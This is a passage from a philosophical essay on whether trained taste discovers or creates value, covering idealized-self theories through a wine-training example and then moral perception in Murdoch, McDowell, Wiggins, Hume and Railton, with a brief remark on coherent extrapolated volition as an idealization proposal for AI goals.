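If she starts with the lean wines, her taste ends at 2.5. She likes the wine at 3 best and finds both rich wines cloying. If she starts with the rich wines, her taste ends at 7.5. She likes the wine at 7 best and finds both lean wines sour. Drinking the same four wines again, in any order and any number of times, never changes her mind. In the first case her taste cannot rise above 3, so she never comes to like the wine at 7. In the second case it cannot fall below 7.

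Before taking either course, she liked the wines at 3 and 7 equally, so her earlier attitudes did not favour either result. Both courses contain the same four bottles, so the difference does not come from which wines she has tried. Her dispositions did not favour either result, because from the start she was disposed to prefer lean wine after one course and rich wine after the other. She already liked red wine, but whichever course she took created her preference between the two styles.

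Sobel's ice cream testers vary the order of the samples so that order won't affect the result. This works because a spoonful of licorice doesn't change the taster's preferences. It would not work for trained taste, where tasting does change them.

A defender of idealization could say that neither course is complete. The drinker who ends at 2.5 has tasted the wine at 9, but she doesn't know what it is like for someone who loves it. To find out, she would need the other palate, and would then have to judge between the two palates from one of them or from neither. Sobel and Rosati raised this difficulty.

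In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes a person who would prefer to be single if she married and would prefer to be married if she stayed single. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. The wine drinker, by contrast, will be pleased with either choice, so her later satisfaction can't help her decide.

### Which idealized self should decide?

Carlsmith discusses theories on which an idealized version of a person determines what is valuable for her, and he worries that such theories may give no determinate answer. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose program contains an explicit instruction to maximise paperclips. An engineer can learn what the robot values by reading the instruction, and idealizing the robot would add little. Human beings have no such instruction, only a tangle of feelings, habits and principles, which idealization is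 supposed to turn into something equally definite. In the wine case, idealization can turn the same tangle into either of two definite tastes.

Such differences might disappear if idealization goes on long enough and people are more adaptable than the drinker in the example. Suppose her taste moves towards any wine within 5 points of it. After one course it is at about 6.9 if the lean wines came first and about 3.1 if the rich ones did. If she then repeats the course with the lean wines first, she ends at about 7.0 in one case and 6.8 in the other, so the order of her first course hardly matters. Her taste still isn't settled, though, because it now follows whatever she drank last. Experiments would be needed to show whether real training is more like this version or the earlier one.

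Carlsmith also considers tolerating some disagreement among a person's possible idealized selves. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs baldness requires, and likewise the idealized selves may agree on a good deal even if they differ on the rest. The lean-trained and the rich-trained drinker would both refuse vinegar, so the novice can safely conclude that vinegar isn't for her. A reader called torekp, commenting on gwern's outline, suggests that when some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may simply be incomparable. This is a sensible view of lean and rich wine, but anyone who holds it must accept that idealization doesn't rank them.

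A theorist who wants a ranking has to pick one idealization as the right one, and Carlsmith argues that this leads to a circle. The theorist might pick it based on the novice's present attitudes, but the novice may be torn about how to train. Telling her to resolve this in the best way is like telling a divided committee to vote on its voting rules using the best voting rule. She might also be wrong about how to train, and if her views about training settle the matter, they don't get the scrutiny that her views about wine receive.

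The theorist might instead ask which course the novice would choose once idealized. The lean-trained drinker would recommend starting with lean wines because sweetness dulls a beginner's palate, while the rich-trained drinker would recommend rich ones because beginners otherwise mistake sourness for depth. Each endorses the training that produced her. Carlsmith thinks such endorsements are too easy to get, since a skilful brainwasher could make his victims approve of the brainwashing. Averaging the two drinkers doesn't help either, because the average of 2.5 and 7.5 is 5, which is where the novice began.

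Ideal advisors face a version of the same problem, even though they set their own tastes aside. Shemmer points out that when an advisor with a fine palate steers a novice away from expensive wine, he relies on an idea of what makes the novice's life go well, which is what the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion, as the facts allow but do not require, and who now wants his actual self to follow him. The actual self may reasonably decline, and Shemmer suggests that this should limit what the informed self can justifiably want for him. By the same reasoning, the lean-trained drinker may love her wines and still not be justified in telling the novice to take the lean course.

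Some proposals for setting the goals of AI systems also rely on idealization. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) would direct an AI system towards what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. gwern notes that this resembles the theories Sobel attacked, so the same criticisms may apply. The designers would also have to decide in what order these hypothetical people learn things, or how to combine the results of different orders. That decision would matter little if people's present wishes already determined the answer, but it would matter more if, as the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic hold, people often construct their preferences only when asked for them, because how they are asked would then affect the result.

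Carlsmith's remaining worry is that idealization encourages a passive attitude to one's own values. A person who treats her idealized self as an authority is always trying to match someone else's verdict. But suppose that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. If she asks what to do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly this situation. That gives her no one else's verdict to match, so she has to make the choice herself.

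Svavarsdóttir suggests that someone who asks whether a thing has value may want only the correct answer, in which case she would be glad to hear it from an oracle. Or she may want to work through the thoughts and feelings that the question raises, and then an oracle would be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when she has just started a thriller. A novice buying one bottle of wine for tonight should listen to the oracle. But if she is wondering what kind of wine drinker to become, she still has the same decision to make after hearing that she would end up loving lean wine after one course of training and rich wine after another.

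Carlsmith concludes that some choices have to create a standard because there is none for them to match. Such choices may seem arbitrary, like picking one of two identical tins from a shelf. He admits that he has no complete answer to this worry, but he expects these choices to differ from arbitrary picks because the chooser isn't indifferent. The wine case gives him some support, since a novice who takes the lean course because she admires the friend who teaches it has a reason for her choice, even though the reason isn't that lean wine is better.

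If Carlsmith is right, the novice can treat both trained drinkers as advisors without being bound by either. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. The novice can likewise look at the two people she might become, decide that both spend too much time on wine, and choose to become neither.

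## Carrying the analogy over to moral perception

Some people notice moral matters that others miss. A good teacher may see that a joke has hurt a quiet pupil when the other adults in the room don't. Several philosophers think people develop this ability much as they develop a trained palate, through practice and correction. If they are right, moral training could help people notice wrongs of a kind they already cared about, or it could lead them to care about new things.

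### The mother-in-law who looks again

The best-known example comes from an essay that the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch wrote in the 1960s. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always childish. M never lets her opinion show, but she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified. Murdoch asks us to imagine that D has moved away or died, so that the change must be in M and not in D's behaviour.

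Murdoch was arguing against philosophers of her day who located morality in choices and actions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* explains, she wanted to show that M is doing something morally important even though her outward behaviour stays the same.

M's attitude changes from hostility to something like affection, and her concepts change too. In *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, Katsafanas (2024) reads M as having reached a deeper understanding of vulgarity and snobbishness, which leads her to revise her view of D. Murdoch thought concepts deepen this way throughout life, so that a person has a different idea of courage at forty than she had at twenty.

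Whether M's perception changes is harder to say. A wine student can taste more wines, but M may have only her memories of D. Katsafanas leaves open where perception ends and belief begins, but he thinks such changes can affect a person's immediate experience. He loved the film *The Goonies* as a child, but when he watched it recently with his own child, its stereotypes struck him as strange without his having to reflect. M might likewise remember D bursting into a room and find that the scene itself now seems cheerful.

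M's old and new words for D don't describe quite the same behaviour, even though a noisy girl and a cheerful one may make the same amount of noise. This gives M an answer to a sceptic who says that only her attitude has changed. An undignified person can't restrain herself when the occasion calls for it, while a spontaneous person may see no need to on most occasions. If M recalls that D was quiet and tactful at a family funeral, she has a reason to prefer "spontaneous" that doesn't depend on her feelings about D.

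M may also have become more generous without becoming more perceptive, like the taster who catches more real differences only because she says "different" more often. We could test this by introducing her to a visitor who really is rude. If she calls him refreshingly direct, she has lowered her standards. If she sees that he is rude and still thinks D isn't, she has probably become better at telling rudeness from high spirits.

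Murdoch imagines that M's new view is accurate but accepts that it need not be. On Katsafanas's reading, she associates better vision with attention, freedom from selfishness, a fuller grasp of concepts, and love. The list resembles Hume's five marks of a true judge, and Katsafanas argues that having these qualities doesn't guarantee seeing accurately. Harriet, in Murdoch's novel *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine*, has all four, yet she fails to notice her husband's nine-year affair and, after he confesses, is tempted to call it a "scrape". Attention can't help anyone work out which view is right if people count as attentive only when they get things right. This is a problem for the possible reply that Harriet missed too much to have really been paying attention.

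Katsafanas also doubts that everyone who looked carefully at D would come to see her as M does, because Murdoch calls M's activity "peculiarly her own". An idealized moral perceiver might then resemble an idealized wine drinker, who must have a particular palate and history.

### Values and colours

If M now sees D better, there must have been something good about D for her to see. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be too strange to exist. Anyone who knew that something was good would know that they should pursue it, and this knowledge would also make them want to. He thought nothing else in the world works like that. John McDowell, whom Murdoch influenced, answered in 1985 that Mackie should have modelled values on colour rather than shape. Mackie had assumed that objective values would have to resemble shape, which an object has whatever anyone's senses are like.

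On this model, a tomato is red if it is such as to look red to people like us in suitable light. We can't explain what redness is without mentioning how things look to us, but a tomato is still red in a closed fridge where nobody sees it. McDowell writes that values are similarly "not brutely there" (quoted in Wojtanowska 2016, *John McDowell's theory of moral sensibility*), meaning that they are not there independently of our sensibility. A remark can still be cruel, though, when nobody in the room notices.

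McDowell also distinguishes values from colours. A red thing only has to cause a certain experience, but a valuable thing has to merit the response it gets. If someone released laughing gas at a funeral, the mourners would laugh, but the funeral wouldn't be funny, because nothing about it merited laughter. McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, adds that the response has to come about through reason, so that a person wants something because she recognises that it merits being wanted.

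This condition excludes the waiter whose employer drilled him to love even numbers of glasses. Even numbers reliably cause his love but don't merit it. But "merit" is itself an evaluative word, so if the waiter insists that even numbers do merit love, McDowell has no neutral test to prove him wrong.

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that the comparison either fails to answer Mackie or puts the reality of values at risk. Much depends on whose responses count. If everyone lost the ability to see red, tomatoes would still be red in the sense that they would look red to people as we actually are. McDowell treats values the same way, so cruelty would still be bad if humanity became blind to it. López de Sa objects that values would then leave some people unmoved, whereas Mackie's puzzle was about values that necessarily motivate. McDowell answers that the puzzle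 was about how values motivate people who recognise them, so nobody needs to claim that values also move people who can't.

McDowell adds that our conception of values is a "work in progress", so "people as we actually are" doesn't mean people who already have everything right. This makes it hard to say whose responses set the standard. If the responses that count are the ones we would have after further progress, McDowell needs something like an idealized judge, and we can ask which training that judge has had.

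McDowell says that a decent upbringing opens people's eyes to moral reasons that were already there. A child learns what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, and then has to see for herself what the next case requires. McDowell doubts that any set of rules could replace this ability. Wojtanowska objects that parents do teach rules, such as that it is wrong to push other children. They do, but a child who knows the rule still has to tell a shove from an attempt to get someone out of the way of a bicycle.

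Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, defends McDowell's related idea that people can't grasp a concept such as "shameful" unless they have at least partly absorbed the values and practices that give it its point. An outsider would resemble the novice who knows a wine's grape and vintage but can't taste what the expert tastes. The analogy is weaker for feelings because, as Wojtanowska points out, McDowell gives emotion almost no role. On his account, recognising what kindness requires is enough to move a kind person, whereas a taster who felt nothing would seem to have missed the point of wine.

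### Properties and responses that develop together

David Wiggins developed a similar view in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), but gave feelings a larger role. Okuda's *デイヴィッド・ウィギンズ「感受的主観主義？」* summarizes the paper in Japanese. Wiggins begins with the simplest subjectivism, on which "this is good" means "I approve of this". This theory can't explain disagreement. If you say a play is good and I say it isn't, we have each reported our own attitude, and both reports may be true.

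Wiggins therefore revises the theory along lines Hume suggested. Something is good if and only if it makes a certain feeling of approval appropriate. You and I can now disagree about whether approval is appropriate. To settle this, we might consult calm, unprejudiced and well-informed judges, as Hume would recommend. But Wiggins thinks a sound judge of art or morals is much harder to identify than a healthy palate. We can easily tell when someone has a heavy cold that impairs their taste, but we have no equally clear way to check whether someone is fit to judge a play.

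Wiggins's alternative starts from the ordinary idea that a good judge is someone who tends to get things right. This idea helps only if we already have some idea of what is right. On his account we do, because we begin with properties and responses that already belong together, such as funniness and amusement. Neither the property nor the response comes first, since we can't say what makes something funny without mentioning amusement, or distinguish amusement from a fit of nervous giggles without mentioning funny things.

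Criticism then changes both. Suppose a small boy laughs whenever anyone falls over. He learns that some falls hurt, and stops laughing at those. When he wonders why other falls still amuse him, he notices that the funniest ones happen to pompous people. Later he laughs at a play in which a pompous man loses an argument and nobody falls over. He now perceives more, and different things amuse him. Wiggins, quoted in McCauley's *Red, Riotous and Wrong* (2007), says that finer perceptions can "intensify and refine responses", and that these responses can then refine perceptions further.

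Because criticism can correct a response, neither a laugh alone nor a majority opinion proves that something is funny. According to Okuda, Wiggins cares about agreement in what people are susceptible to, not in what they say. Wiggins accepts that our responses have a particular history and that people with another history may not share them. He asks only that each side try to understand how the difference arose.

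The account is circular because it explains the funny in terms of appropriate amusement, and appropriate amusement in terms of the funny. Kivy objected to a circle in Hume, but Wiggins accepts his own because he wants to show how the concept works, not to define it for someone who lacks it. Rossi and Tappolet, in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, think we can still learn something about evidence from the circle. When we want to know whether a person is admirable, we have nothing more basic to consult than our admiration.

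### Is "discovered or created?" a false choice?

Shelley suggests in *Is Beauty Subjective* that we might ask how beauty is both subjective and objective, instead of asking which it is. Wiggins's account suggests that we might similarly ask how we both discover and create values. The boy didn't decide that pompous people should be funny, but we can't explain what he found in them without mentioning amusement.

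This seems to describe correctly how such a pair develops, but it doesn't settle whether values depend on us. Rossi and Tappolet agree that the concept of the admirable and the emotion of admiration belong together, yet they hold that admirable people would be admirable whatever anyone felt. The description also leaves open what a particular person cared about before her training.

One example is condescension and the resentment it merits. People in a small town have always said their doctor is kind. He pats their hands and doesn't trouble them with details. Over the years, a few patients feel faintly irritated, talk to each other about it, and begin to call his manner condescending. They learn to tell a gentle doctor from one who treats adults as children, and their irritation grows into resentment.

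A retired headmistress has always insisted that people treat her as an intelligent adult, but her doctor's hand-patting distracted her from how little he told her. Learning to recognise condescension reveals a value she already had. Her neighbour has always wanted respect without thinking much about what it involves. The conversations specify that value by leading her to conclude that respect includes hearing her own test results. Another patient was glad to leave every decision to the doctor, and nothing she cared about gave her a reason to make those decisions herself. If she now cares about making them for its own sake, the conversations have created a value.

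The doctor may have been condescending all along. If so, the last patient discovered something about him and also came to value something new, so her change involved both discovery and the creation of a value.

### Does the comparison start from a sound view of beauty?

The argument from taste to morals assumes that aesthetic value, at least, depends on our responses. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, notes that response-dependent accounts of aesthetic value have motivated similar accounts in ethics. In 2012 Michael Watkins and James Shelley argued that the popularity of these accounts in aesthetics rests on mistakes. They reject the common view that a painting is valuable as a means to something else, such as a good experience, and that only a response-dependent account can explain this. They also reject the common views that only such an account can explain why aesthetic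 value has so much to do with human beings, and that objections to response-dependence in other fields are weaker in aesthetics.

The belief about human beings could be wrong. Gardeners care which plants slugs won't eat, and without gardeners perhaps nobody would classify plants this way, but the plants would still repel slugs. Similarly, human concerns could explain why we pick out graceful things without making their grace depend on our responses.

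King's distinction between two kinds of response-dependence offers a partial reply. On a dispositional account, a beautiful thing is one that tends to produce a certain response, while on a fittingness account it is one that makes that response fitting. King thinks fittingness accounts have advantages, though they also have difficulties. McDowell and Wiggins are closer to the fittingness view, and they needn't treat a painting as a means to anything, because admiration can fit a painting that nobody happens to enjoy. But a critic can ask why admiration fits. If it fits because the painting is good, then goodness seems to come first and admiration only helps us detect it. Wiggins would refuse to put either first, which is consistent but gives the critic little reason to agree.

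Training would still matter if Watkins and Shelley were right. Johnston argues that someone who has never been moved by the particular ways things are charming, banal or horrific is ignorant of those values. So a person might have to learn a response to know a value that doesn't depend on that response. Taste could then still be a good model of how people learn about moral values, even if it were a poor model of what those values are.

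### When familiarity dulls the response

Tastes can also wear out. A joke may be hilarious the first time and tedious the hundredth. People then say it isn't funny any more, and nobody corrects them. Millgram argued in 1999 that if values were like secondary qualities, moral values would wear out too. He asks us to imagine a hundredth holocaust. If our horror had faded by then, the comparison seems to imply that this holocaust wouldn't really be evil. He concludes that the comparison either fails for moral values or would require a radical revision of morality.

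McCauley replies that a holocaust merits horror whether or not people can still feel it, and that a virtuous person will go on feeling it. He notes that although a knock-knock joke soon becomes boring, someone with a developed sense of humour may never tire of Oscar Wilde. He also argues that moral situations don't repeat themselves as jokes do. That argument is weaker, because reports of similar atrocities can numb people even when no two are the same.

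Millgram considers the appeal to merit and thinks that our sense of what merits horror would fade too. It might, but people often keep a judgement after the feeling has gone. A comedian on the hundredth night of a tour doesn't laugh at her own joke, but she still knows it is funny and tells it to new audiences. A surgeon in an emergency department may stop being upset by injuries and still treat them just as urgently. If she stopped hurrying too, her colleagues could remind her how she used to respond, and she might well agree that she had lost something.

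Millgram gives a verse version of his case in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*. He observes that anyone can paint a red thing green, and suggests that values would be open to similar interference. The difference between causing a response and meriting one helps McDowell here. A propaganda film might lead viewers to approve of a massacre, but it would change only their responses, and the massacre would merit horror as much as before.

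### The bully who "just sees"

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn objects that McDowell's view encourages complacency. Blackburn divides moral judgement into an input, which describes a situation, and an output, which is an attitude towards it. McDowell combines them, so that someone who sees a remark as cruel already has something against it. Blackburn imagines a boarding-school bully who teases Jimmy, a shy newcomer. The bully "just sees" that Jimmy is a suitable target. When we criticise him, he can answer that we are blind to what he sees. Blackburn thinks we could challenge him better by separating the description from the attitude and asking whether a frightened boy who hesitates to answer back deserves to be teased.

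Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, broadly share Blackburn's outlook but reject this argument. They say the bully probably does think it wrong to tease shy people, but other attitudes override that thought when he meets Jimmy, so he may only need a talking-to. If he lacks the attitude, someone will have to teach it to him, which is also the only remedy Blackburn's theory offers. They add that, for McDowell, what people can see depends on training, as when someone learns to hear jazz as more than noise, so the bully has no reason to treat his present view of Jimmy as final.

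This shows that McDowell's theory gives the bully no special protection, but he still can't use it to work out whether he or his critics need more training. McDowell allows that a person can be right and be unable to persuade everyone, and the bully could say this about himself. The bully's critics would do better to discuss, as Wiggins recommends, whether anything about Jimmy merits contempt. They can start from facts the bully accepts, such as the fact that Jimmy's hands are shaking. McDowell's view allows this, because someone who sees the teasing as cruel can still describe Jimmy's hands.

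### What training does to moral perception

Jenkin (2023), in *Perceptual Learning*, reviews how far such training might change what people perceive. In indirect moral perception, a person perceives the ordinary features that make something right or wrong, such as a deliberate mispronunciation of a foreign name or a dismissive gesture. The senses can plainly learn to pick up such sounds and gestures. If the person already objects to contempt, this training reveals that value by helping her notice where contempt occurs.

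In direct moral perception, she would perceive the wrongness itself. Some philosophers think people can learn to do this as their moral knowledge starts to influence what they perceive. It is less clear how the senses could learn this without help from thought, since wrongness is so abstract. Jenkin takes the large differences in people's moral sensitivity as a sign that learning plays some part. But the experiments in the review mostly concern skills such as reading X-rays and playing chess, so they support the moral cases only by analogy.

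*Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* (2018) also points out that people who sex chicks or follow speech are not conscious of the precise cues they use. If moral perception is similar, someone might reliably notice cruelty without being able to say how. Others would then find it harder to correct her through the kind of criticism Wiggins describes.

Training can also make moral perception worse. Jenkin discusses an experiment by Eberhardt and colleagues in which prompting people to think of crime drew their attention towards Black faces. Media portrayals may teach people this association, and the biased attention may then strengthen it. Jenkin also considers the possibility of "expert sadists". In Dickens's *Great Expectations*, Miss Havisham raises Estella to despise displays of emotion and to enjoy tormenting men. Estella might see a suitor's tears as contemptible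 just as immediately as M comes to see D's high spirits as charming, so that immediacy is no evidence that either of them is right.

People can't directly choose which patterns their perception picks up, but they can choose what to expose themselves to, direct their attention, and reward successful learning. M directed her attention when she decided to look at D again. Miss Havisham could use all three methods on Estella, so the methods of a moral education don't show whether it has made someone a better judge.

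## Where moral values differ from matters of taste

Miss Havisham's training of Estella to feel contempt is morally troubling, but few people would mind which wines Estella came to love if her palate had been trained just as thoroughly. Hume also treats taste and morals differently near the end of his essay, when he asks how a critic should judge old books whose authors lived by other customs.

### Harmless customs and vicious manners

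Hume wants critics to make allowance for harmless old customs, just as we keep portraits of our ancestors despite their outdated clothes. But ancient poets, sometimes even Homer, describe inhumane conduct without blaming it, and Hume counts this as a flaw in their poems. He can excuse the poet and still not enjoy the work, because "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." The freedom from prejudice he asks of critics therefore doesn't require them to share a poet's inhumane sentiments.

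Mistaken beliefs about the world bother Hume much less, because a reader can adopt them with a small effort of imagination. Pagan gods are therefore no fault in Homer. Religion spoils a work only when it becomes superstition or bigotry. In the French tragedy *Athalie*, the high priest Joad finds Josabet with an enemy of their faith and asks whether she isn't afraid that the earth will open and flames devour them both. Parisians applauded such speeches, but Hume thought the zeal in them disfigured a very fine play.

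"I cannot" and "nor is it proper" are separate claims. Hume supports the first by saying that it takes "a very violent effort" to change moral feelings that long custom has made familiar. He probably exaggerates, since plenty of gentle people cheer for gangsters during a film. The difficulty also doesn't show that the feelings are right, because custom can make cruel feelings familiar too. The second claim is that a man who is confident of his moral standard should not pervert his feelings, even for a moment, to oblige a writer.

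Suppose a woman learns that she would come to love a bitter liqueur. She could ignore this or buy a bottle. If she learned instead that after years of reading and reflection she would approve of humiliating prisoners, then under Hume's rule she should refuse these new moral feelings, and she might reasonably suspect that something went wrong during the idealization.

The trouble is that the rule depends on her confidence, and people can be confident and wrong. A slave-owner of Hume's day who heard that his idealized self would be horrified by slavery could have refused in the same words. Hume himself wrote, with no sign of doubt, that Roman Catholicism essentially inspires violent hatred of every other form of worship. (Cultural universalism was in vogue in eighteenth-century Europe, as *Aesthetic Hedonism* notes, which may have made such confidence easier.)

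Whether someone has a reason to listen to his idealized self depends partly on what produced the change in values. The slave-owner may already pity a beaten horse, and his idealized self may differ only in having learned what happens in the hold of a slave ship. If so, his own pity gives him a reason to listen. The woman's idealized self may have lost her pity by guarding prisoners, in which case the woman has no such reason. Cases in which training creates a moral value are harder, because the person has no earlier feeling that supports the change.

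### Who pays for a new taste

Moral claims protect others, while a taste mainly affects the person who has it. The pop fan who could train herself to love opera had to weigh only her own present and future standards. Suppose she could learn to love bear-baiting instead. Her enjoyment might rise just as much, but the bear would suffer as badly after her training as before it. However she weighed her present and future standards, she would not be counting the bear's suffering.

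One reply is that tastes affect other people too. If a town council loves bare concrete, everyone who crosses the square has to live with it. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen (2023) accepts that misjudging art can do lasting harm, for example when audiences are systematically biased against women artists or artists of colour. He still thinks quirky views about art are relatively safe compared with quirky theories about vaccines.

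The reply shows that we can criticize a taste on moral grounds, but not that the criticism is itself a matter of taste. Someone who objects to the biased audience is saying that it treats the artists unfairly, and she might object just as strongly if she disliked their paintings.

### Noticing cruelty and caring about it

People may decline to learn about wine, but they seem obliged to notice cruelty. A teacher who says she never learned to notice when the children were frightened is admitting a failing, whereas a dinner guest who says he never learned to taste tannin is only describing himself. Hume counts delicate taste as part of a person's perfection, so he would think that a person who can't perceive beauty lacks something too, but most people who lack delicate taste don't wrong anyone as a result.

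A defender of the analogy can point out that some people do have to train their senses, as a cook has to learn to smell bad fish. The defender can add that nobody has to notice every cruelty, since a nurse who registered every slight on a busy ward might be too worn out to help by evening. These are fair points, but the cook has to learn because her guests could fall ill, so her duty also comes from the need to protect other people. A larger problem is that we can't use a duty to notice to decide which distinctions matter, because a snob may insist just as firmly that nobody has a right to overlook bad table manners.

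Noticing that something matters morally may also require more of a person than noticing that it is beautiful. In *Practical Beauty*, Shortt calls moral judgements essentially practical and the appreciation of beauty essentially disinterested, although both rely on a struggle to make sense of our shared human nature. A person can find a waterfall beautiful without needing to do anything about it, but someone who judges that a child is being bullied and feels no pull to help seems not to have fully understood what is happening.

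Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, denies that the last person must have misunderstood anything. His example is Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats and breaks promises whenever it suits him. In Railton's version, the knave can tell people who really are just from those who only seem so, and he uses the distinction in his plans. He can admit that his attitude is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?" The knave can recognize justice without valuing it, just as a wine panellist can describe every sample correctly and still prefer beer.

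If Railton is right, a person can reach the correct verdict about taste or morals and remain unmoved by it. This indifference matters more to other people in the moral case, because the knave might steal from his neighbours, while the panellist poses no threat to anyone.

### Disagreements that can last

Hume thought that readers who prefer Ovid and readers who prefer Tacitus can differ without either being at fault. Kölbel (2016), in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, holds that whether a judge applies an aesthetic concept correctly can depend on personal features of that judge. He includes concepts of personal taste, so one diner can be right to call durian delicious and another right to deny it. He also tries to explain why some aesthetic questions still seem to have experts. Few people would accept a similar account of cruelty, on which a man who loves dog fights could be right,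 given his temperament, that they aren't cruel.

Nguyen suggests that people may even arrange their aesthetic lives to make disagreements last, because they enjoy disagreeing. He and his friends sometimes spend time after dinner ranking Nicolas Cage's films by how Cage-like they are, and a final answer would spoil the evening. By contrast, people who disagree about whether to free a prisoner shouldn't prolong the argument for fun, because the prisoner is waiting for the result.

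The contrast is less sharp than these examples suggest. A vegetarian and a butcher can stay friends for forty years without settling their moral disagreement, while a jury with one prize to award has to settle a disagreement about taste. Needing an answer also doesn't show that a correct one exists. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road must agree which side to take, even if neither side was correct before they agreed.

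Perhaps people already agree more about morals than about beauty. Hume warns that part of this agreement comes from language, because a word like "virtue" implies praise. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praise prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses seems to enjoy lying, while in Fénelon's story Ulysses' son risks his life rather than tell the smallest lie. Hume adds that whoever invented the word "charity" and used it approvingly had already taught people to be charitable.

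Hanson (2018), in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, finds more agreement about morals than about beauty, even about particular considerations. Most people accept that keeping a promise or giving pleasure counts in favour of an act, and that lying or stealing counts against it. It is hard to find anything so widely accepted as counting towards beauty. Hume's warning that such agreement may be only about words applies to stealing, since calling an act "stealing" already implies that the person had no right to take the thing. It doesn't apply to giving pleasure, which people can describe without praising it. So some of the agreement seems to be about morals themselves.

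### What an emptied cask can settle

Sancho's kinsmen could point to the key and the leather thong at the bottom of the cask. Hume says their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but convincing every bystander would have been harder.

*Aesthetic value, moral value, and the ambitions of naturalism* (Railton 1998) begins with a modern version of the story. Some American journalists in Germany poured wine from numbered bottles into unlabelled cups, and professional tasters tried to name the number. The tasters did so well that one journalist suspected a trick and secretly mixed two wines. The first taster asked whether the cup had been empty before the wine was poured, because he tasted some of number ten and something more like number seventeen. This is only an anecdote, and even experts failed the larger test of blended wines, but the German tasters may have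 known those particular bottles well.

People can often check a moral judge this way. If a teacher says that a joke hurt a quiet pupil, a colleague can ask the pupil, or notice that she has started eating lunch alone. If an employee hears contempt in a manager's polite remarks, the manager's private messages may prove her right.

In both morals and taste, people can check what a judge perceived more easily than the value she placed on it. No message can prove that contempt is wrong, just as the key didn't prove that a taste of leather makes a wine worse. Moral judges also have evidence that tasters lack, because the pupil can explain how the joke affected her. Her word isn't final, since a child who has learned to expect mockery may say that she didn't mind.

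### The courtiers

In an invented example, a girl of fourteen arrives at a royal court where people show their rank by how deeply they bow and where they sit at table. At first she can't tell a bow to a count from a bow to a marquis. After ten years she can spot a bow that is a finger's width too shallow.

A sceptical visitor tests her with 50 pairs of unequal bows and 50 pairs of equal ones. She reports a difference in 45 of the unequal pairs and 5 of the equal ones, which gives her a d′ of about 2.6, the same as the expert taster in the earlier table. She then watches people greet 40 strangers and names each stranger's rank. The official register of titles, which provides an independent check like the key in the cask, confirms 38 of her answers.

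She also cares about rank for its own sake. She turns down a rich suitor because the marriage would seat her sister below a baron's widow. When a revolution abolishes titles, she goes on seating guests by their old rank in her rented rooms, though none of them notices and she gains nothing by it. Her training created this value. As a girl she cared only about pleasing her aunt, who would have been just as pleased if she had learned the harp.

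The other courtiers agree with her in nearly every case. They have delicacy and long practice, have compared thousands of bows, and judge their own cousins as strictly as strangers. A joint verdict from such people would carry some weight on a question about wine.

None of this shows that rank matters morally. Suppose a kitchen maid falls ill with a fever, and the doctor sees to a count's headache first. The courtiers can prove that the count outranks her, but their skill at detecting his rank gives no reason to treat his headache as more urgent than her fever. By contrast, a wine lover who can pick out the leathery wine and sincerely loves it usually needs no further reason to drink it.

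A shallow bow may humiliate a marquis, and if it does, people have a moral reason to bow properly to him. A courtier could argue that this shows rank matters. But the reason is the marquis's humiliation, which he suffers only because of his own training. If the court stopped giving these lessons, future marquises wouldn't mind a shallow bow, but the maid's fever would still hurt her.

### What else a moral distinction needs

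This suggests that a moral distinction must matter to somebody even without training, as the maid's fever does and the depth of a bow does not. But this test is too strict, because people sometimes have to learn that someone is wronging them. The patients with the hand-patting doctor needed years of conversation to recognise his condescension.

A better test of a distinction is whether its defenders could give the people who lose by it a reason that doesn't rely on the disputed training. The patients can tell the doctor that he made decisions about their bodies without informing them. He can understand this complaint even if he has never learned to hear condescension in his own voice. The courtiers could tell the maid that ranks keep the peace. That is the right kind of reason, and she can ask for evidence that it's true, but it wouldn't explain why a headache should come before a fever.

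The courtiers might borrow from McDowell and say that only someone with a proper upbringing can see what rank demands. The test excludes only a defence that rests entirely on the lessons under dispute, so people can still draw on the rest of their upbringing. But the test assumes that we owe the maid a reason, which is already a moral idea, and a courtier who rejects that idea won't be persuaded by it.

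Railton offers a less obviously moral starting point. He says that a realist about any subject needs facts that are independent, meaning that they hold whether or not anyone thinks they do, and that provide feedback, meaning that they can influence what people perceive and do. Rank has little independence, because a title exists only if people recognise it. The fever continues whatever the courtiers believe, and if it spreads upstairs, they may learn that they were wrong.

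Railton compares value with taste, starting with sugar. When I say that I find sugar sweet, I mean that in ordinary circumstances it produces a certain sensation in me. Railton thinks wanting something is similar, since it excites a positive attitude in me because of what I am like, what it is like and the setting in which I encounter it. But wants can rest on ignorance, so he bases his account of a person's good on the wishes of an ideal advisor instead. According to *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, this account underlies a related account of moral value.

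On Railton's account, what is morally right is what would be rational from a social point of view, which gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. The courtier's love of precedence counts as one of her interests, alongside the maid's interest in seeing a doctor, and the courtier's ten years of refinement give it no extra weight. So although a well-informed drinker's wishes for her actual self may determine which wine is good for her, one person's wishes can't determine what is right, however well trained that person is.

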